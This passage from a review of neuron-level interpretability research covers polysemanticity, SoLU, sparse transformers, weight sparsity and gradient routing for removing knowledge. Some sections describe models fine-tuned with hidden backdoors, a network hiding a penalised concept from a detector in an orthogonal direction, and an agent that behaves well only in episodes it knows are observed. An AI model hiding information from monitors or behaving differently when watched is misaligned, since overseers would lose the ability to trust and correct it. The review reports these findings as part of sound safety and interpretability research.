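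Cammarata found similar results in mixture-of-experts models and in models with up to trillions of parameters. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, because the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed.

The count also depends on how one treats weak activations. One neuron in Cammarata's audit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. With made-up numbers, its activity might look like this:

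| Subject | Active tokens | Activation | Share of active tokens | Share of squared activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The *Titanic* | 60 | 10 | 21% | 82% |
| Other voyages | 30 | 4 | 10% | 7% |
| Steam engines | 200 | 2 | 69% | 11% |

This neuron is a *Titanic* neuron if only activations above half the maximum count, but mostly a steam-engine neuron if every activation counts equally. Cammarata gives more weight to strong activations. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

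Errors in the tools can also make neurons seem to respond to more unrelated features than they do. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The automated tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

### Descriptions that predict activity

A description that merely sounds plausible is weak evidence, so Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions could predict what neurons do. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in three steps:

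1. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of the neurons' influence comes from their strong activations.
2. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with a much larger effect than the others.
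3. AI agents experimented on the neurons and described them in plain language. Another model then used the descriptions to predict the neurons' activity.

With a description, the second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because hardly any random text mentions the *Titanic*; separating the *Titanic* from other ships would require a more exact description. The token-by-token test is harder. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's strong activations and substituted values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could repair. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

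Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes.

### What a neuron adds to the model

A neuron in a transformer can respond to unrelated inputs, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector w to the residual stream. Its activation h determines the size and sign of that multiple, so the neuron adds h·w.

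*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in text about either a password-cracking program called John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has a simple meaning.

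In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is a different measure from Cammarata's 90 per cent. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative never adds both at once, so Shone and Dunlap's measure wouldn't count it as mixed.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Facts are more spread out across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

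A particular decision can depend on surprisingly few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, it has to prefer "does" to "do". They estimated each neuron's effect on this preference, kept the neurons with the largest effects and replaced the activity of the rest with its average. If m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, the faithfulness of the remaining circuit is

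(m with the circuit − m with every neuron averaged) / (m with the full model − m with every neuron averaged)

Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 when every neuron is averaged and 4.8 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. In the experiments, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and averaging only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two neurons.

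Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues trace this partly to where researchers measured. Many had measured the layer's output, after a matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When Arora and colleagues also used a better estimate of each neuron's effect, circuits of neurons were as small and faithful as circuits built from an autoencoder's features.

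A small circuit can still contain shared neurons, because a neuron that helps with verbs may do something else in other sentences. The experiment shows that one decision uses few neurons, which makes that decision easier to study even if those neurons also have other functions.

### Disagreements about the evidence

Explaining a whole prediction takes many more neurons than explaining the choice of a verb form. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous group, extended the first of Tigges and colleagues' tests to 23 open models. For each model, they measured how many neurons must stay on for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

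| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a larger model may use more knowledge for each token. But it means that reading all the neurons behind a single prediction gets harder as models grow, even if each neuron is readable.

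The group also questions the figure of 92.2 per cent. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, unchanged and did not count its neurons. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent for the same loss.

Routers may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group found that neurons responded strongly to only a few distinct tokens, but this held only among the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues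 used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Another objection is that success on ordinary text may not be enough, because safety researchers want explanations mainly for unusual situations. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) raises this in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The blogger also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Tigges and colleagues went beyond their collection of existing text by generating strongly activating texts, but these test whether a description finds more of what a neuron is known to detect. They would not reveal an unexpected second function that appears only in a jailbreak.

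Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a change inside the model affects the words it will produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages over many positions in text, and that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. This noise could hide a neuron's second concept or add one that isn't there, so it might bias the figure of 1 per cent in either direction. Shone and Dunlap also switch neurons off and move their outputs between layers, so they don't rely on the lens alone.

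A readable output can also have several parts, like the channels in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. In that paper, neurons with a single coherent meaning stand out because they have extreme effects on a few words and little effect on the rest.

People can also disagree about what counts as one job for a neuron. The description "detects V shapes" covers both a cat and a car, and with enough ingenuity one could find something in common between almost any two inputs. Tigges and colleagues therefore look at how the model uses the neuron. If the same earlier parts of the model drive it and the same later parts use its output, they assign the activations to one mode even when the texts look unrelated. Cammarata thinks the exact score matters less than why features share a neuron. inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test the figure of 90 per cent.

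Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that neurons should mix features less than the residual stream does, because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and superposition in both places would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into components, which showed fewer active components than neurons. On this view, superposition exists but mostly affects how layers communicate, and someone who reads individual neurons could largely avoid it.

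### How neurons change during training

The language-model results so far describe finished models. Any theory of training has to predict mostly readable neurons at the end, but many different courses of training could produce them. The InceptionV1 experiments are more informative about training, because Cammarata changed the architecture or size and trained the network again.

Cammarata proposes that neurons develop by "recursive generalization", adding meanings related to the ones they already have. In one language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic, although each new meaning followed from the one before.

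The gradient equations suggest why growth might work this way. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it, and a neuron with a smoother activation function learns mostly from those. For example, the word "diy" activates an "iy" detector from the start. If a stronger response to "diy" reduces the loss, the neuron's weights move towards whatever else is typical of "diy", such as talk of tools and home repairs. Other phrases from the same contexts then begin to activate the neuron and can change it further. An input unrelated to the neuron's current meaning gives it little or no gradient.

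Cammarata and colleagues suggested the idea in a 2021 paper on image models. Cammarata has since followed neurons through training and reports the same pattern everywhere. In a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, even the least readable neurons Cammarata could find had spread into neighbouring concepts. Cammarata chose these cases because they were difficult, which makes them better evidence than "diy". But a neuron's path is easier to see as sensible once its final meanings are known. A stricter test would be to predict, from a half-trained model, which meaning each neuron will add next and compare the predictions with chance.

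The claim that neurons split into finer ones is based on a different kind of comparison. Cammarata compared separately trained networks of different sizes and found broad neurons in the small ones and specific neurons in the large ones. The number of neurons in a layer is fixed during training, so one car neuron can't divide into ten, and no neuron in the small network has a particular counterpart in the large one. The comparison shows that having more neurons leads to finer features, but the specific neurons in a large network did not necessarily start out broad.

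Neurons can also change roles more drastically. In image networks trained from scratch, some units first detect simple concepts such as roads and later detect more complex ones such as cars. When such a network trains on a new task, a dog detector can turn into a waterfall detector. Roads and cars often appear together, so the first change fits Cammarata's account, but dogs and waterfalls have no obvious connection.

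Zhou, Zheng and colleagues saw shifts inside experts during pre-training, which is some evidence of change in language models. But they measured how important neurons were, not what they represented, so a neuron could have kept representing the same thing while its importance to the model rose or fell.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data, is easier to study neuron by neuron. It starts from the existing weights, so researchers can compare each neuron with its earlier state. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison for models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor that a particular input triggers. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already acquired in pre-training. This helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, because the changed neurons still had recognizable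 meanings.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

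## Training methods meant to make neurons readable

Researchers have tried to influence which neurons learn which features during training. Jermyn and colleagues changed the starting biases, Wang changed the starting weight scales, and Rossigneux and Haroun made groups of neurons compete. A recurring worry, especially in language models, is that a method makes the neurons look more readable while the features that no longer fit move to a part of the network that nobody checks.

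### Neurons that suppress each other

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed how the neurons in a layer compete. The common GELU activation multiplies a neuron's weighted sum by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that sum. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) uses a factor that depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₘ))

The factors add up to 1, so a neuron with a large weighted sum suppresses the others. Nowlan's soft competition used the same kind of formula to divide up the learning, rather than to scale the outputs as here.

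In a layer of eight neurons, a pattern of weighted sums has length 4 if one neuron has the value 4 and the rest have 0, or if four neurons have the value 2 and the rest have 0. SoLU shortens the first pattern to 3.5 and the second to 0.9, so a feature keeps most of its strength only if it is concentrated on one neuron.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following the activation function with a LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. The models then performed like ordinary ones within 5 per cent of their size, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent. But in the example, the LayerNorm brings both patterns to length 2.8, so the spread-out pattern regains the strength that SoLU took away.

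To test readability, three of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They looked for a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons with such a rule from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. That difference is about five of the 60 neurons tested from each model and could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU doesn't account for all of the improvement.

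The readability test covers only strong activations, which SoLU is designed to clean up. One researcher therefore sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among the weak activations, unrelated inputs were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result is what one would expect if other features were passing through the layer as weak activity, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. They later became more pessimistic about the readability test. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, instead used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a model after training.

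### Eight active neurons at a time

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a stricter form of competition between neurons. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and set all but the K most active neurons in each layer to zero. In their main model, K is 8 and each layer has 8,192 neurons.

They tested it with another language model, which described a neuron from the passages that activated it most. Using only this description, the model then had to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The average accuracy over 100 neurons was:

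| Network | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, small | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse network | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse network | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Width alone helped a little, but the limit on active neurons helped much more. Nothing in training rewarded a high score on this test, and the new passages included weaker activations as well as strong ones, so the results are better evidence than the quick inspections of SoLU neurons.

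The sparse network needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. From 35 trained models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time also produces dead neurons, as in competitive learning. Although the researchers reset rarely active neurons every 1,000 steps, 3.5 per cent of neurons were dead in the main model and 22.9 per cent in one twice as wide.

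Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This suggests that a layer can mix features when it has to compress many clean ones, although ordinary training doesn't involve copying a sparse layer. The limit applies only to the neurons, so features could still mix in the attention heads or the residual stream.

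### Weights held at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about one weight in 1,000 left. A neuron with so few connections can't combine many unrelated features or send its output widely. They also set a mild limit on activity, with a quarter of the neurons active at a time.

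The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with similar overall loss. Removing the circuit alone ruined the model's performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not compensate for its loss.

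One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons in the first layer. One is active for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

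Small circuits aren't necessarily understandable, so Gao and colleagues also tested their understanding of one by using it to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had not used such lists to find the circuit, so this is strong evidence that they had understood it.

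Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Current chips are built for dense blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little computation. Many neurons also die, even though the researchers guaranteed each neuron at least four nonzero weights. The researchers suspect this guarantee keeps some useless neurons alive, which may make a random sample of neurons look less readable. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also did other things.

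In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested the nonzero weights without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least three quarters of the damage, restoring the weight only elsewhere undid at most a quarter, and the rule covered no more than half of the text.

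| Model | Weights with a rule that passes on the text used to write it | Weights whose rule reliably passes on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12% | 0.4% |

The two story models, which Drori trained in 2026, make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a dataset. Sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold, but nine out of ten surviving weights in the sparse story model still have no reliable short rule. The first column gives results on the same text that produced the explanations, which can be misleading. Pythia's weights look 30 times more readable there than on new text.

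### Connections with a length

An L1 penalty charges the same for every connection of a given strength. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave each neuron a position in space and made longer connections more expensive. The penalty is proportional to

sum over all connections of (length × absolute weight)

This breaks permutation symmetry, because a neuron's position now affects the loss. Suppose two inputs sit above two neurons, a straight connection has length 1 and a diagonal one has length 2. If each input connects only to the neuron diagonally across from it, with a weight of 1, the penalty is 4. Swapping the neurons along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged and cuts the penalty on these connections to 2. Gradient descent can't swap them in small steps without passing through worse networks, so the training procedure tries swaps directly. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired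 Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarizes the method as "L1 + Local + Swap".

On simple tasks, the resulting networks separate into modules visible in a drawing of the weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes using a penalty or a special choice of starting weights for a similar purpose. Either method makes the neurons easier to divide into clusters, with little loss of accuracy.

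Modular wiring is weak evidence of readable neurons, though, because a module can contain ten neurons that each mix all of its features. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports on a vision transformer whose weights became more modular when the researchers removed most of them after training. Its computation did not become simpler, since the circuits for individual decisions used at least as large a share of the surviving weights as before. Gao and colleagues' language models, by contrast, were trained under the limit on their weights, which may be why their circuits shrank. But the two studies also used different kinds of model and different tests.

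### Choosing which neurons learn

With these methods, nobody decides in advance which neuron gets which feature. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the researcher decide which examples may change which neurons. Let mᵢ(x) be 1 if example x may change neuron i and 0 if it may not. In the one-layer network from the beginning, a neuron's weights then change at the rates

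dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ × average of mᵢ(x) r(x) σ′(wᵢ·x) x

daᵢ/dt = average of r(x) σ(wᵢ·x)

The masks don't affect the network's output, so all the neurons still share the residual r. They also don't affect the output weights aᵢ, so the excluded examples can still influence neuron i through aᵢ.

Cloud and colleagues first trained an autoencoder that compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half and 5 to 9 to the other, and added an L1 penalty. To check whether the second half also held information about 0 to 4, they trained a separate decoder on that half alone, without letting it influence the 32 numbers. This decoder could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blurry image every time. The separation would not have happened by itself, since an autoencoder trained on only one set of digits can also reconstruct the other.

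When a few examples are routed to one part of a network, that part can also learn related ones. In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, that coordinate also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", and adding a single number to it made the model write about California.

Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned a feature from the labelled examples, they also reduce the error on similar unlabelled ones, which leaves the other neurons less to learn. The two-neuron example at the beginning works the same way, except that the head start there came from luck. Absorption requires the chosen neurons to be active on unlabelled examples, and it disappeared when the researchers used a separate expert that processed only the labelled ones.

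### Removing what the chosen neurons learned

If a capability sits in known neurons, one can remove it by deleting them. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tried to restore the virology capability with two examples. After this, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology texts, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The difference remained when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the deletion had removed more than vocabulary. However, the initial rise in loss on ordinary text shows that the deleted neurons had also been important for ordinary text.

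Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed the gap in the masks by blocking changes to all of a neuron's weights, including its output weights. They also switched off the chosen neurons on clearly harmless text, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which took about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

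To find out whether biology was still hidden somewhere, they measured how much biology text the model needed to relearn it:

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
| --- | --- |
| RMU, which alters a finished model | 13 million |
| Leaving biology articles out of the training data | 85 million |
| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science as well | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 92 million |

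Relearning took as long as in a model that had never seen the articles, which is good evidence that the knowledge was gone. This also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that most methods applied to finished models only hide knowledge. In tests on very small models, with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge leaked into the other neurons as model size increased. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same masking to mixture-of-experts models, so that developers can remove whole experts.

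Routing doesn't make individual neurons readable. In one of Shilov and colleagues' experiments, 64 neurons per layer held a bilingual model's knowledge of Spanish. Someone who looked at one of these neurons would know it had something to do with Spanish, but not whether it handled verbs or greetings.

### Training against a detector

A more recent idea is to use interpretability tools to guide training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes rules about which concepts a model may express and which it may rely on. For instance, a model that screens job applications should not use the applicant's gender. Training can enforce such a rule by measuring the concept inside the model.

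These methods carry the greatest risk of hidden features, because the measurement becomes part of the training goal. Suppose a detector reads gender from a layer's activity h as the inner product u·h, and training penalizes (u·h)². The network can bring the detector's reading to zero by dropping the information or by moving it to a direction at right angles to u, where later layers can still use it. If gender helps predict the hiring decisions in the training data, the main loss favours moving the information over dropping it.

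Training a new detector afterwards, without letting it influence the model, would expose this simple kind of hiding. Cloud and colleagues used a separate decoder for this purpose with the digits. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* calls for a more rigorous science of such training.

A readability score can also mislead when no gradient is used to raise it, if researchers select which neurons to measure. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) reports a score of 0.829 out of 1 for networks trained without the usual backward pass. But the score covers only the 20 neurons per layer whose top images were most alike, and the explanations were tested on those same images. The score is a fair description of the best neurons but gives little information about the rest.

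### Whether ordinary models need steering

If Cammarata is right that most neurons in modern networks are already readable, most of these methods solve a problem that has largely gone away. Some of the apparent mixing is also a measurement error. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may seem to mix meanings because it detects the form of a single word that has several meanings. In GPT-2, correcting for this reclassified 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic.

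Korznikov and colleagues found that descriptions of neurons in their ordinary networks worked little better than guessing, which seems to contradict Cammarata's findings. But those networks were tiny, and small networks tend to have broader neurons. The language model that wrote the descriptions was also weak by current standards. A fair comparison would run the same test, with the same tools, on a sparse model and a large ordinary one.

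It is also unclear whether making neurons readable makes a model perform worse. Results from SoLU without the LayerNorm suggest that models lose ability when they can't spread features over neurons, but InceptionV1 became more readable through changes that also help deep networks learn. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites one study in which less monosemantic models performed better and another in which monosemanticity rose with ability, and calls the question unsettled. Another option is to try to separate mixed neurons after training. *DUNE* (2026) aims to do this without making the model's predictions worse.

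Weight sparsity could still help even if every neuron in an ordinary model were readable. This is because inneratom-ai's counts suggest that a single prediction involves too many neurons to follow by hand, and sparse models have smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to become as capable as the best ordinary ones, so they propose training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with linear maps that translate between the two. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which shifted its prediction toward the other mark. For a large model, they suggest that the sparse model cover only a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal.

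Gradient routing can also control what a model learns when the model's behaviour gives too little information. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost, but the training program could detect which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes these were. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost in those episodes and to walk to nearby ghosts in the others. With gradient routing, the observed episodes trained one expert for diamonds and another for ghosts, and the researchers then used only the diamond expert. With 5 per cent of episodes observed, this worked about as well as the other methods with six times as many observed episodes. The task used a grid of 25 squares, and the method works only if the part of the model that remains can act sensibly on its own.
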